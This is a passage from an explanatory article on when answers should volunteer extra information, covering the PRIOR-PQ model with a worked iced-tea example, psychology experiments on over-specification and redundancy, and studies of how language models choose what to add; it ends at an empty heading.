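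We can check the questioner's part of this with the utilities in Linglib. On a scale from 0 to 10, a customer who wants iced tea gets 9.62 from iced tea, 5.69 from iced coffee, 3.61 from soda, 2.37 from Chardonnay and 3.4 from leaving with nothing. Suppose each drink has an even chance of being in stock and she can place only one order. If she asks nothing, she should order the tea, which gives her 6.51 on average. If she asks about the tea first, she gets it half the time and can try for the coffee the rest of the time, which raises the average to 7.08. If she asks about the soda instead, she will order the tea whatever the answer, so her average stays at 6.51.

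A question about iced tea is therefore evidence that the customer wants iced tea. The strength of that evidence depends on how rationally she chooses her question. Linglib includes a proof that the bartender's confidence approaches certainty as the customer's choice becomes perfectly rational. Van Rooy considered this perfectly rational case.

The pragmatic answerer then gives each possible answer r a utility:

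(1 − β) · log L₀(w|r) + β · E[V(D, r)] − c · C(r)

The symbols have these meanings:

- w is the actual state of the world, here what the bar has in stock.
- L₀(w|r) is the probability that a literal listener gives to that state after hearing r. Its natural logarithm measures how informative the answer is.
- D is a decision problem, and V(D, r) is how well someone with that problem can do after hearing r.
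- E takes the average of V over the possible decision problems, weighted by how likely each one is given the question.
- β is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight on action relevance. The remaining weight, 1 − β, goes to information.
- C(r) is the cost of the answer, and c sets how much cost matters.

This is the form that applies when the answerer knows the true state. As before, he chooses an answer by softmax.

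For scenes like the one in the bar, the full model predicts that 62% of replies will name only the competitor, 22% will name no alternative, 14% will name the similar option, and less than 1% each will give the exhaustive answer or name the unrelated option. This matches the main pattern of the human replies, except that 10% of them listed everything. In the credit card study, the model assigned exhaustive answers probabilities of 0.75, 0.66 and 0.12 for the three questions, consistent with the finding that people gave far fewer lists in reply to one question than to the other two.

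### The iced tea example in numbers

Linglib contains a simplified version of PRIOR-PQ small enough to work through by hand. It has five possible answers, eight states (each of the three alternatives may or may not be in stock) and four decision problems (one for each drink the customer might want most). The bartender thinks she is five times as likely to want iced tea as any one of the other drinks, so the weights are 5/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/8. The full model derives these weights from the customer's choice of question, but the simplified version sets them by hand.

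To find the expected value of mentioning the coffee, we average what it is worth to each of these customers. It is worth 5.69 to one who wants tea, 9.52 to one who wants coffee, 3.96 to one who wants soda and 2.55 to one who wants Chardonnay. The weighted average is 5.56. The cost C(r) is the number of drinks mentioned, and both β and c are 0.96, the values that best fitted the human replies in the full model. The utility of mentioning the coffee is then:

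0.04 × log(1/4) + 0.96 × 5.56 − 0.96 × 1 ≈ 4.32

The last column of the table is our calculation from Linglib's values.

| Answer | L₀(w\|r) | Expected value | Cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, but we have iced coffee | 1/4 | 5.56 | 1 | 4.32 |
| No, we have iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay | 1 | 7.13 | 3 | 3.97 |
| No | 1/8 | 3.40 | 0 | 3.18 |
| No, but we have soda | 1/4 | 4.24 | 1 | 3.05 |
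| No, but we have Chardonnay | 1/4 | 3.31 | 1 | 2.17 |

The answer mentioning coffee has the highest utility, as it should. All three answers are equally informative and take the same effort to say, so the coffee answer ranks above the soda and Chardonnay answers only because it is more valuable to the customer.

The simplified version calculates the value of each answer as if the customer had to take the drink it mentions. Mentioning the Chardonnay therefore has a lower expected value than saying "no", even though she could ignore the wine. If she can also leave with nothing, three of the expected values rise slightly, but the five answers stay in the same order.

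The exhaustive answer has by far the highest expected value, at 7.13. It does not help a customer who wants iced tea, because she would choose the coffee anyway. Its advantage comes entirely from the 3/8 chance that she wanted one of the other drinks. It does not rank first only because of the penalty for mentioning three drinks instead of one.

By our calculation, the iced coffee is the best answer when c is between about 0.78 and 2.1. Below that range the bartender should list everything, and above it he should just say "no". The fitted value of 0.96 is not far above the lower limit.

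The lower threshold also depends on how well the bartender knows what the customer wants, because in this model a long answer makes up for not knowing the questioner's purpose. If he were certain she wanted iced tea, the full list would be worth no more to her than the coffee alone, and he should list everything only if c were below about 0.03. If he thought she was equally likely to want any of the four drinks, the threshold would rise to about 1.5, so the list would be the best answer with c at 0.96.

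The simplified version gets one comparison wrong. It ranks the full list above a bare "no", but people gave a bare "no" about twice as often as the full list, and the full model also predicts a bare "no" far more often. This may be due to the value of c rather than the basic structure, since raising c to 1.5 gives the order coffee, "no", soda, full list, Chardonnay, which matches the human replies. But we chose that value after seeing the replies, so the match is not evidence for the model.

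### What the researchers had to supply

One objection is that the researchers gave the model much of what an answerer would normally have to work out. They specified the options, the questions the customer could have asked, the kinds of answer the bartender could give and the decision problems the customer could have. They also took the utilities from people's ratings. If raters say that iced coffee is the best substitute for iced tea, we would expect the model to offer it.

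In the model's defence, the raters didn't see the scenes, and their ratings don't determine the answer by themselves. In the worked example, the full list has the highest expected value, so the formula is needed to explain why the bartender stops after one drink. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that a language model's ratings agree closely with people's, so researchers may be able to apply the formula to new situations without new surveys.

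The list of decision problems is harder to defend. Tsvilodub and colleagues asked 35 people to read scenes that left out the available options and write down three goals the questioner might have. Only 35% of the goals were to get the requested item. Another 42% were more specific to the situation, such as getting the item for a friend, and 17% were to get more general information. PRIOR-PQ represents the customer's purpose only as a preference for one of the drinks. That may be good enough in a bar, where a customer buying for a friend probably still wants something like iced tea, but it would poorly represent the reasons someone might have for typing "explain inflation".

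Another objection is that β differed widely between studies, at 0.96 in the iced tea study and 0.29 in the blanket study. Taken at face value, these numbers mean that people cared almost entirely about the questioner's decision in the first study and mostly about conveying information in the second. According to Linglib, the researchers' online files also give different values for the blanket study, from another fit of the model. Treating β as a fixed fact about how people answer questions would be unwise.

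The difference matters less than it seems to, because β weighs two quantities measured on different scales. In the worked example, the expected values range over almost four points and the logarithms over about two, and neither scale has a natural unit. The main prediction also holds if we set β to 0.29 in that example and keep c at 0.96. The iced coffee still comes first, though the bare "no" moves above the full list. The coffee loses its advantage over the soda only if β is 0. The results therefore support giving action relevance some weight, but they don't establish how much in a new situation.

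The cost term is the hardest part of the model to apply to chat assistants, because it isn't clear whose cost it is. In the basic Rational Speech Act model, it is the speaker's effort. Benz and Stevens likewise subtract it from the speaker's utility and not the hearer's, though they add that including it in both would make no difference to the games they analyse. Tsvilodub and colleagues describe the costs in PRIOR-PQ as production costs. But in the full model, the questioner also subtracts the cost of the expected answer when choosing a question, as if a long answer were a burden to her too.

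For people typing replies in an experiment, a longer list takes longer both to write and to read. We can roughly estimate c from their replies, but we can't tell how much of it is the answerer's effort and how much is consideration for the questioner. A chat assistant can add another line with almost no effort, but the user still has to read it. Tsvilodub and colleagues remark that the costs in cognitive models may have no clear counterpart in a language model. If c stands only for the effort of writing, it should be close to zero for an assistant, and under the formula the assistant would list everything. If c also includes the reader's time and attention, it has to be estimated by measuring how extra detail affects readers.

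## What extra detail does to the person who receives it

Extra detail takes effort to read. It can also help people find things, lead them to false conclusions, or make the important part of an answer less convincing. Researchers have mostly studied these other effects using descriptions of objects and remarks about people, not answers to questions, so it's unclear how far their results apply to a chat assistant.

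### Rounding the time

If a stranger asks for the time when your watch shows 3:08, you will probably say "ten past three". This is slightly wrong, but it makes no difference to someone with an appointment at half past. Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber (2002) argue in *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time* that people round to spare the listener effort. On this view, based on relevance theory, the exact minute is padding unless the listener needs it.

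A simpler explanation is that people round to save themselves effort. Analogue watches mark no finer than five-minute intervals, so reading the exact minute takes some work. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers asked male science students at a Paris university for the time and noted what kind of watch each wore. A student with a digital watch can read the exact time aloud, so rounding takes him an extra step.

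The experimenter didn't look at the time on the watches, so the researchers estimated how many people rounded from the percentage of answers that were multiples of five minutes. A fifth of all times are multiples of five by chance, so if that percentage is s, the estimated proportion of people who round is (s − 20)/80. Among the 38 students with digital watches, 65.8% of answers were multiples of five, which gives an estimate of about 57%. The estimate for the 49 students with analogue watches was 97%.

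The difference suggests that people round partly to save themselves effort, but saving effort can't explain why more than half of the digital group rounded. Habit might, since someone who always says "ten past three" may do so without thinking about the listener. People may also round because they don't trust their watches to the minute.

Two further experiments, both with people who wore analogue watches, varied what the experimenter seemed to need. In a shopping centre in Lille, the experimenter either just asked for the time or also held up a watch and said it was going wrong. In a Paris park, the experimenters asked for the time and mentioned an appointment.

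| Situation | Estimated share who rounded |
|---|---|
| The experimenter just asked for the time | 94% |
| The experimenter wanted to set a watch | 49% |
| The appointment was 16 to 30 minutes away | 97% |
| The appointment was less than 15 minutes away | 75% |

Laziness, habit and distrust of watches should be about equally common in the two shopping-centre groups, and in the two park groups. They therefore can't easily explain why people rounded less when a minute or two mattered more. The result with the appointments is more surprising, because people had to work out for themselves that precision would help, from how soon the appointment was. The effect was smaller, though, and most of them still rounded.

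In *Striving for optimal relevance when answering questions* (2008), Gibbs and Bryant reported four more experiments on questions about the time. They also analysed the hesitations and delays in people's replies, and argued that even an "uh" or "um" can help the listener see that a rounded time is good enough. But a speaker may hesitate just because he is still reading his watch.

The main weakness of the rounding studies, for our purposes, is that Van der Henst and colleagues observed only the speakers. They assume that "3:10" is easier to process than "3:08" but don't test it. Their experiments show that people adjust their precision to what the questioner seems to need, but not that the questioner benefits. But these were real answers to real questions, so they are fairly close to what a chat assistant does. A user who asks how far away the Moon is probably wants to hear "about 384,000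 km". Most people wouldn't need to know how the distance varies over a month, but someone calculating an orbit would.

### Finding the right object

When a speaker over-specifies an object, researchers can measure the effect on the listener more directly, by tracking how quickly the listener finds it. *Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?* (Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira, 2006) used small displays of real objects, such as an apple on a towel, an empty towel and an empty box. The researchers first had ten students tell a partner how to move the objects. Even when there was only one apple, the students gave unnecessary detail 30% of the time, for example by calling it "the apple on the towel".

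In a second experiment, 22 students rated instructions on a scale from 1 to 5. "Put the apple in the box" averaged 4.91, while "Put the apple on the towel in the box" averaged 4.3, a statistically significant difference. Engelhardt and colleagues then corrected a flaw in some of the other instructions and repeated the test. The longer instructions again scored lower, but the difference wasn't significant. They concluded that people judge over-described instructions to be no worse than concise ones, but the results don't clearly show this.

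In the third experiment, the researchers tracked the eye movements of 20 students as they followed the instructions. When students heard "Put the apple on the towel in the box", they tended to glance at the empty towel. They also looked at the box about 300 milliseconds later than when they heard the short version. Nearly all of them still moved the apple to the right place.

This delay may have little to do with the amount of information. "Put the apple on the towel" is a complete instruction, so listeners briefly took the towel to be the destination. Engelhardt and colleagues attribute the mistake to how people analyse a sentence as they hear it, especially one with "put", which requires a destination. "Put the red apple in the box" would not cause the same confusion.

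Studies disagree about whether unnecessary adjectives like "red" help the listener. Engelhardt, Demiral and Ferreira, in *Over-specified referring expressions impair comprehension*, measured how quickly people turned their attention to an object after hearing a phrase such as "the red square", and concluded that an unnecessary adjective makes comprehension harder. *ERP indices of situated reference in visual contexts* recorded brain activity and concluded that extra information makes comprehension easier.

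Word order also matters. Fukumura and Carminati report in *How does over-specification affect referent identification?* that when people see the objects while hearing the description, a second adjective doesn't help them identify the right object early if the first has already singled it out. This holds even if the second names a very noticeable feature.

*When redundancy is useful* (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) argues that many seemingly unnecessary adjectives are useful. Suppose there are three pins, a big blue one, a big red one and a small blue one, and a speaker wants the small one. "The small pin" is enough, but people routinely say "the small blue pin". They are much less likely to add the size when the colour is enough. They also mention unusual colours more often. In the studies Degen and colleagues review, people never called a lone yellow banana "the yellow banana", but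 they nearly always mentioned the colour of a blue one.

The basic Rational Speech Act model can't explain this, because it treats a word as either true or false of an object. "Small" is true of only one pin, so a listener who hears it is certain which pin the speaker means, and adding "blue" takes effort without helping the listener. Degen and colleagues instead allow a word to fit an object better or worse. People may disagree about whether a pin is small, but its colour is usually obvious.

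We can see how this works with some made-up numbers. Suppose "small" fits the small pin with a value of 0.8 and each big pin with a value of 0.2, while "blue" fits a blue pin with a value of 0.99 and a red pin with a value of 0.01. We multiply the values when the speaker uses both words. The probability that the listener picks the right pin is its value divided by the total for all three:

- "small": 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2) ≈ 67%
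- "small blue": 0.792 / (0.792 + 0.198 + 0.002) ≈ 80%

Adding "blue" helps because it almost rules out the red pin. If a small red pin replaces the big blue one, the colour is enough. "Blue" alone then gives the right pin a probability of 98%, and adding "small" raises this only to 99%. A speaker who weighs these gains against the effort of an extra word will therefore add colours more often than sizes, as people do.

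This shows that redundancy can be rational, but the model is meant to predict what speakers say. People's habit of adding colours doesn't prove that the colours help listeners find things faster. The model also doesn't conflict with the delay that Engelhardt and colleagues found, because it covers only adjectives before the noun, not phrases such as "on the towel".

Engelhardt and colleagues' claim that listeners tolerate over-description is in dispute. In *Are speakers and listeners 'only moderately Gricean'?*, Davies and Katsos (2013) found that listeners are sensitive to too much information as well as too little, and attributed the earlier result to other features of the situation. Engelhardt and colleagues replied in *Are listeners 'fully' Gricean?* that they had not meant that people were completely insensitive to excess. Both sides could accept that people notice unnecessary words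 but often forgive them, perhaps because they can see how the words might have helped.

These findings apply most directly when a chat assistant is helping a user find something she can see. "Click the blue Export button at the top right" over-specifies the button if there is only one, but the extra detail may well save her some searching. We can learn much less from these experiments about answers like "No, but we have iced coffee", which may tell the customer something she didn't know.

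### Looking for a reason

Listeners also use extra words as clues to what a speaker is thinking. *Talker-Specific Generalization of Pragmatic Inferences* (Pogue, Kurumada and Tanenhaus, 2016) describes an experiment by Sedivy and colleagues in which people saw a tall glass, a short glass, a tall pitcher and an unrelated object such as a key, and heard "Pick up the tall glass". As soon as they heard "tall", they began to look at the tall glass, although the word also fitted the pitcher. They seem to have assumed that the speaker had a reason for saying "tall", and only the glass had a shorter counterpart.

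This assumption can mislead people when a speaker mentions something obvious. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, wrote 24 short stories about everyday routines. In one, John comes home from the grocery store, and his roommate Susan tells another roommate that he paid the cashier. Nearly everyone pays for their groceries, so it is odd of her to mention it.

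Readers used a slider from "Never" (0) to "Always" (100) to estimate how often John pays. For comparison, other readers gave estimates without seeing Susan's remark. The researchers ran three versions of the experiment, with 700 people in each. The table gives the average ratings for all the stories.

| Form of the remark | Rating without the remark | Rating with the remark |
|---|---|---|
| "He paid the cashier!" | 86 | 72 |
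| "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier." | 85 | 74 |
| "He paid the cashier." | 86 | 80 |

Susan's remark made readers less confident that John usually pays. It had little effect when the story had already said that he was typically broke and didn't usually pay, since Susan then had an obvious reason to mention it. In the version with the exclamation mark, saying that he "got some apples" didn't lower readers' estimates of how often he buys apples, so the punctuation alone can't explain the result.

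The drop was less than half as large when the remark ended with a full stop instead of an exclamation mark. Kravtchenko and Demberg suggest that readers look harder for a reason when something signals that the speaker made the remark deliberately. Without such a signal, readers may think Susan is rambling or is about to say something more interesting about the cashier.

An average drop of 13 or 14 points could mean that everyone became slightly less certain, or that some readers changed their minds a lot. In *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?*, Ryzhova, Mayn and Demberg (2023) repeated the experiment with the exclamation mark and asked people to explain their ratings. They again found a drop of about 13 points, in data from 193 people.

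The most common kind of explanation, with 528 examples, was that the behaviour must be unusual for the person in the story. For example, when a story mentioned that Mary, a journalist, had eaten at a restaurant, one reader suggested that she might sometimes go to restaurants just to interview people. Ratings given with this kind of explanation averaged only 52, much lower than when readers drew no such inference, so some readers' beliefs changed a lot. A few others considered the inference and rejected it. Ryzhova and colleagues also found that people with better reasoning skills were more likely to draw the inference, which suggests that it doesn't come from careless reading.

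In these stories, readers overheard a remark made to someone else, but an answer could plausibly have the same effect, as when a waiter who is asked whether the fish is fresh adds that nobody has been ill today. Grice gave this kind of danger as a reason for a rule against saying too much, and the experiments show that it is real. They also suggest that stating the obvious is riskier than adding a detail whose purpose is clear. A customer who is told about iced coffee can easily see why it was mentioned and has little need to look for a hidden reason.

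Listeners could protect themselves by learning which speakers say too much and reading less into the details those speakers add. Pogue and colleagues tested whether people learn to identify such speakers. Participants followed instructions from two recorded speakers. One said things like "Click on the big cake" when there was only one cake, and the other said "Click on the cake". Participants then read new instructions and guessed which speaker had given each one. Some contained an unnecessary colour, such as "Click on the wide green bottle" when "wide" was enough.

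Unnecessary colours in an instruction made no reliable difference to which speaker participants thought had given it. If they had concluded that the first speaker generally says too much, they should have attributed those instructions to that speaker. When an instruction used a size word they hadn't heard before, such as "wide", they chose the over-informative speaker 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

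People did notice how the speakers differed. In a follow-up where every adjective was unnecessary, participants attributed 85% of the instructions with adjectives to the speaker who had used them before. In the main experiment's questionnaire, 23% of participants found this speaker clearer and more helpful, while 45% found the extra words redundant and potentially confusing.

Participants did draw conclusions about speakers who said too little. After hearing someone say "Click on the cake" when there were two cakes, they attributed 68% of a new set of ambiguous instructions to that speaker. Pogue and colleagues think the difference arises because people over-describe things so often that doing it reveals little about a particular speaker. But each experiment had only about 32 participants, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

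Listeners can learn to discount extra words if someone gives them a reason. In a study by Grodner and Sedivy that Pogue and colleagues cite, people stopped reading meaning into adjectives after being told that the speaker had an impairment that caused language problems. Without such a warning, someone who gets a wordy answer may keep assuming that each detail serves a purpose.

### Weakening the relevant facts

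Irrelevant details can also make people give less weight to relevant ones. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981), in *The Dilution Effect*, found that people made less extreme predictions about someone when they read irrelevant facts alongside the relevant ones. Suppose you ask a friend whether a builder is reliable. If the dilution effect applies here, "He missed three deadlines last year, he has two daughters and he drives a white van" will put you off less than "He missed three deadlines last year", even though the daughters and the van should make no difference.

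One possible explanation is that the extra facts make the builder seem less like a typical unreliable builder. Another is that you assume your friend mentioned the daughters for a reason, and so take them as a sign that the builder is responsible.

Pogue and colleagues discuss a similar disagreement about the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous. People read that Linda is a college-educated woman who cares deeply about social issues, then rate her as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But people may be treating the description as part of a conversation, in which speakers include what matters, rather than as a logic puzzle.

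If dilution happens because people assume each fact is relevant, it should be strongest when they trust the answerer to choose what they need to know. It should be weaker when they read a database record, because nobody chose its contents for them. If irrelevant facts instead just make a person seem less typical, dilution should be about as strong in both cases.

Participants in the original research made predictions about people rather than reading answers to questions they had asked, so the results may not fully apply to chat assistants. If they do, warnings are the most worrying case. Suppose a user asks whether she can take two medicines together, and the answer contains one serious warning and five trivial ones. She could read every word and still give the serious warning less weight than if it had been the only one.

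## Whether language models add what people would add

If irrelevant details can weaken a warning, a chat assistant that answers well must know which addition is relevant and leave out the rest. An answerer can have one of these abilities without the other. Suppose a customer asks for iced tea and the bar has none. A bartender who recites the whole menu mentions the iced coffee, but we can't tell whether he knows it is the best substitute. A bartender who says "No, but we have Chardonnay" keeps his answer short but offers the wrong drink.

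### GPT-3 and the blanket scenes

In 2023, Tsvilodub and colleagues gave language models the same written scenes that they gave people. They looked most closely at a version of GPT-3, an early model from OpenAI, and varied its prompt, which is the text a model receives before it replies. They used four kinds of prompt:

1. The scene and the question, with nothing before them.
2. The same, after a worked example consisting of another scene, a question and a good answer.
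3. The same, after an example that explains how to choose an answer but stops before giving one.
4. The same, after an example with both the explanation and the answer.

In one example, a barbecue host has pork sausages, vegan burgers, grilled potatoes and beef burgers, and someone asks for grilled zucchini. According to the explanation, this person may want vegetarian food, which counts against the sausages and beef burgers, and the potatoes are the closest option to zucchini. The answer offers only the potatoes.

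The table gives the results for scenes like the one with the blanket, where the same question can serve two purposes. It leaves out mixed selections, bare refusals and other replies.

| Answerer | Only the competitor | Only the most similar item | Only the unrelated item | Every option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 10% | 0% | 3% |
| GPT-3, no example | 6% | 9% | 0% | 42% |
| GPT-3, explanation only | 28% | 4% | 3% | 39% |
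| GPT-3, example answer | 54% | 18% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-3, explanation and answer | 45% | 14% | 5% | 9% |

The explanation made GPT-3 name the competitor much more often but barely reduced the share of full lists, which the example answer eliminated. This is probably because the explanation covers only how to compare the options, while the example also shows where a good answer stops. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 was very sensitive to examples showing the intended form of an answer, and that these mattered more than a description of the reasoning.

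The example answer seems to have helped GPT-3 more with leaving options out than with choosing which one to mention. With the example, GPT-3 named the competitor alone about twice as often as one of the two poorer choices alone. The ratio was four to one with only the explanation, and about three to one for people. These ratios are rough because they come from only 12 vignettes.

Another of the researchers' measures supports the opposite conclusion. They counted every mention of each item and found that GPT-3 switched reliably between the sleeping bag and the bubble wrap only when it had seen an example answer. But a full list mentions both items whatever the purpose, so if GPT-3 often gave full lists, this measure would hide any preference it had.

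Two details make GPT-3's 54% less impressive next to the human 33%. The competitor always came first in the models' list of options, while people saw the options in random order. GPT-3 also did well only when its example showed that the questioner's purpose was what mattered. With the prompts from the first experiment, it was more likely than people to offer everything or the item most like a blanket.

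Some older models could only copy a stretch of text from the scene. In scenes like the one in the bar, several of these named the competitor nearly as often as people did, but none came close to the human rate in the blanket scenes. This fits the suspicion that a model can find the iced coffee through general similarity alone, but not the bubble wrap.

People may list fewer items to save typing, so Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that penalizing length might make models' answers more like people's. Such a penalty would shorten the lists but wouldn't help a model choose between the sleeping bag and the carpet. GPT-3 also stopped listing everything when given a single example, without any penalty, so its long answers look more like a default than a fixed limit. That default varied between versions. The version in the table never gave a bare refusal, while the previous one gave bare refusals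 in up to half of its answers, depending on the prompt.

### Language models inside the cognitive model

PRIOR-PQ, the model that infers the questioner's decision problem from her question, works only after researchers have written down the possible goals, questions and answers. In 2025, Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to remove this limitation by giving parts of the job to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. They used it in two roles. As a proposer, it generated possibilities, and as an evaluator, it judged them. In the bar example, the version with the most modules works roughly like this:

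1. GPT-4o-mini proposes goals that the customer might have.
2. It rates from 0 to 100 how happy someone with each goal would be with each drink.
3. It proposes three questions that the customer could have asked.
4. The program uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each goal is, given the question she did ask.
5. GPT-4o-mini proposes ten answers, and judges whether each one is true.
6. The program scores the answers by how much they tell her and how well they serve her likely goals, and turns the scores into probabilities.

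Other versions used fewer modules. At one extreme, GPT-4o-mini supplied only the usefulness ratings. At the other, a single prompt described the whole chain of reasoning with the barbecue example, and GPT-4o-mini did everything in one step.

The researchers compared each version's answers with people's, using the five kinds of answer from the first experiment: the competitor, the similar option, the unrelated option, every option and no option. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

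JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

P and Q are the two sets of proportions, M is their average, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The result is zero if the two sets are identical. An answerer that gave all five kinds equally often would differ from people by 0.154, so the researchers scored each version by how much it improved on that figure.

The version with the most modules appeared to fit best, along with one that asked GPT-4o-mini directly how likely someone with a particular goal would be to ask the question. Most of the rest came close to the original PRIOR-PQ, but the single long prompt fitted people less well than the versions that asked how likely the question was. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the task needs to be broken down at least to some extent. They also point out that a version with many modules calls the language model many times, so some of its advantage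 could come from extra computation.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings of usefulness were close to people's, with a correlation of 0.92. In effect, it rated iced coffee as more useful than Chardonnay to someone who wants iced tea. Tsvilodub and colleagues also compared ratings for the items in the blanket scenes, where agreement was also close (R² = 0.87).

The language model was surprisingly bad at judging whether longer answers were true. It could tell whether a plain "yes" or "no" was correct, but it made more mistakes with answers such as "I'm sorry, we don't have iced tea. We have Chardonnay", even though the scene listed what the bar had. Versions of the program that combined these judgments with ready-made answers predicted too many replies offering only the unrelated option, which people never gave. When the program checked the longer answers by rule instead, it predicted too many full lists.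 A model can therefore rate sensibly how relevant each drink is and still choose a poor answer.

The goals the program proposed were plausible but narrower than people's. They mostly concerned the requested item or specific preferences such as dietary restrictions, while people more often imagined social reasons. Removing the goals made only a small difference in the version that asked how likely the question was, so the good fit is weak evidence that the program was reasoning about goals.

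The fit is even weaker evidence about the ability to leave things out. The version with the most modules had no penalty for long answers, although PRIOR-PQ relies on one to keep the bartender from listing everything. GPT-4o-mini often proposed several wordings of the same answer, which may have had a similar effect. If five candidates offer the iced coffee, one lists the menu and all six score equally, the model is five times as likely to offer the coffee as to list the menu. Tsvilodub and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole result, because a version with a fixed set of answers favoured the competitor about as strongly. But when GPT-4o-mini proposed fewer than ten answers, the full list and the bare "no" were usually missing, and the researchers added both by hand.

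### The closest thing to a rerun

The same study partly repeats the 2023 comparison. The researchers gave the 30 scenes from the first experiment to three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 model, using the four kinds of prompt. The table shows how far each model's answers were from people's, so lower is better. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model size | No example | Explanation only | Example answer | Explanation and answer |
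|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 14 billion | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 32 billion | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

None of these figures is clearly better than the 0.154 for an answerer that gives all five kinds of answer equally often. The largest model again gave too many full lists, both with no example and with the explanation and answer together. The pattern across prompts only partly matched GPT-3's. An example answer was more useful than an explanation for the largest model, but not for the middle one, and the smallest did best with no example. Prompting advice based on one model may therefore be wrong for another.

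The 42% figure comes from Qwen-2.5, a 2024 model. No published study appears to have given these scenes to the leading models of 2026, so we shouldn't assume that today's assistants list every option.

Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, later built programs similar to the hybrid model for describing objects and working out what speakers imply. As in the hybrid model, the language models proposed good alternatives and were better at intuitive judgments than at judging formal properties. None of these tasks involved deciding what to add to an answer.

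### Volunteering information in open conversation

All of these scenes tell the answerer what there is to offer. In most conversations, he has to find the addition himself. Qi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *PRAGMATICQA*, collected 6,873 questions and answers from conversations in which he did. They paired paid online workers to talk about a topic such as a film, a game or a band, and let them indicate which topics interested them. One worker, the student, asked questions. The other, the teacher, answered them from fan-written encyclopedia pages that the student couldn't see. For each question, the teacher had three tasks:

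1. Mark the passages that answer the question literally, or choose "yes", "no" or "I don't know".
2. Mark further passages that might answer what the student will ask next.
3. Combine the two into a conversational reply.

The second task resembles the way HAM-ANS anticipated a caller's next question, but a person makes the choice and the subject could be almost anything in popular culture. The literal passages averaged about 13 words per question and the additional ones about 23. These lengths don't measure how much people volunteer on their own, because the instructions asked for additions and both workers earned more if the conversation lasted longer.

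The teachers' additions varied in quality. When one student asked when the first Zelda game came out, the teacher added that its success had led to sequels, which a curious beginner might want to know. When another asked whether Taylor Swift has a signature colour, the teacher didn't know, but mentioned that Swift had won a national poetry contest in fourth grade, which has little to do with the question. By Qi and colleagues' count, 41% of the additional passages answered a likely follow-up question, 25% helped to keep the conversation going, and 22% did some of both.

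To test a model, Qi and colleagues remove the literal passages from both the model's additions and the teacher's, then measure how far the remaining words overlap. The score, called F1, combines precision P, the share of the model's words that the teacher also chose, with recall R, the share of the teacher's words that the model found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For example, suppose the teacher adds 20 words and the model adds 40, of which ten match. Precision is 25%, recall is 50% and F1 is about 33%. If the model had added only the ten matching words, F1 would have been about 67%. The score rewards both finding the right addition and leaving out the rest. But it treats one teacher's choice as correct, although, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge, a student could usually ask several different things next, so a model that told the Swift fan about album covers would score close to zero.

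Qi and colleagues tested a small model that searched the pages for relevant passages and then wrote a reply. Its best score for additions was 5.7 out of 100 on topics it hadn't seen in training, compared with about 12 for literal answers. Much of the problem was the search, which found only about 5% of the passages the teachers had used when it returned five passages. Returning 50 raised this to 15%, but the score for additions fell slightly, to 4.9.

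The small model also invented details. A page about Batman describes a happy childhood until the age of about eight, but the model changed the age to twenty. A false addition can be harmful even when it is relevant and brief, and the student hadn't asked for this one.

### Newer tests of choosing what to add

More recent studies have tested newer models, but mostly on one ability at a time. One such ability is working out what the questioner has in mind, which an answerer has to do before choosing what to add. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested this ability with questions such as "Why did Sally open the window?" The right answer depends on whether the questioner is wondering why Sally didn't turn on the air conditioning or why Sally, and not Frank, did something about the heat.

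People and four language models read 15 short scenes and chose the most likely of three meanings for each. In 10 scenes, the meaning that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose most often was also the one people chose most often. Llama-3.1-70B, a much older model, matched people in 12, while two small models matched them in six and five, about as many as guessing would produce. With so few scenes, the difference between the top two models means little. The models also had to reply with a single letter, which left no room to reason, so they might do better in an ordinary conversation.

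Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026), in *ProactBench*, tested whether models act on needs a user hasn't stated. They gave 16 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, conversations with simulated users and scored the replies at 624 points in them. In one conversation, a user preparing an event has finished the paperwork and mentions loading the car after work the next day. A good reply suggests packing in reverse order, so that the projector stand and extension cord come out first, while a poor one just wishes the user a safe drive.

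In the middle of a task, the highest pass rate was 73% when models had to draw on one detail the user had mentioned, and 75% when they had to combine several. Once the user had signalled that the task was finished, the highest pass rate was only 37%, by GPT-5.5, and 14 of the 16 models passed less than 20% of the time. Another language model did the scoring, and the choice of scorer affected the size of GPT-5.5's lead, but this last stage was the hardest regardless of the scorer.

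Harfi and colleagues classified 1,079 of the failures at this stage, from eight of the models. In 44% of them the model closed with something generic, such as an offer of further help, and in 45% it repeated what it had already provided. In both cases the model padded its answer without adding what would have helped.

People seem to value the better additions. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite its replies after reading each reply's scoring guide, and raters preferred the new version in 80% of the 144 comparisons that weren't ties. Harfi and colleagues attribute the models' failures to their default behavior rather than a limit on what they can do. This is plausible, and GPT-3 responded similarly to a single example. But the scoring guide described what kind of addition to look for, so the result doesn't show that the model could have found it unaided.

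Even a well-chosen addition may be unwelcome. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) argues that an assistant that finds a gap in a user's knowledge still has to decide whether to mention it, and warns that assistants can overwhelm people with speculative possibilities. *PROPER Agents* (2026) describes a system that first identifies what is missing and then decides what to prioritise, instead of simply writing longer responses. The system made replies more useful in three subject areas, most of all where users had overlooked a risk, a constraint or a trade-off.

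### Newer tests of leaving things out

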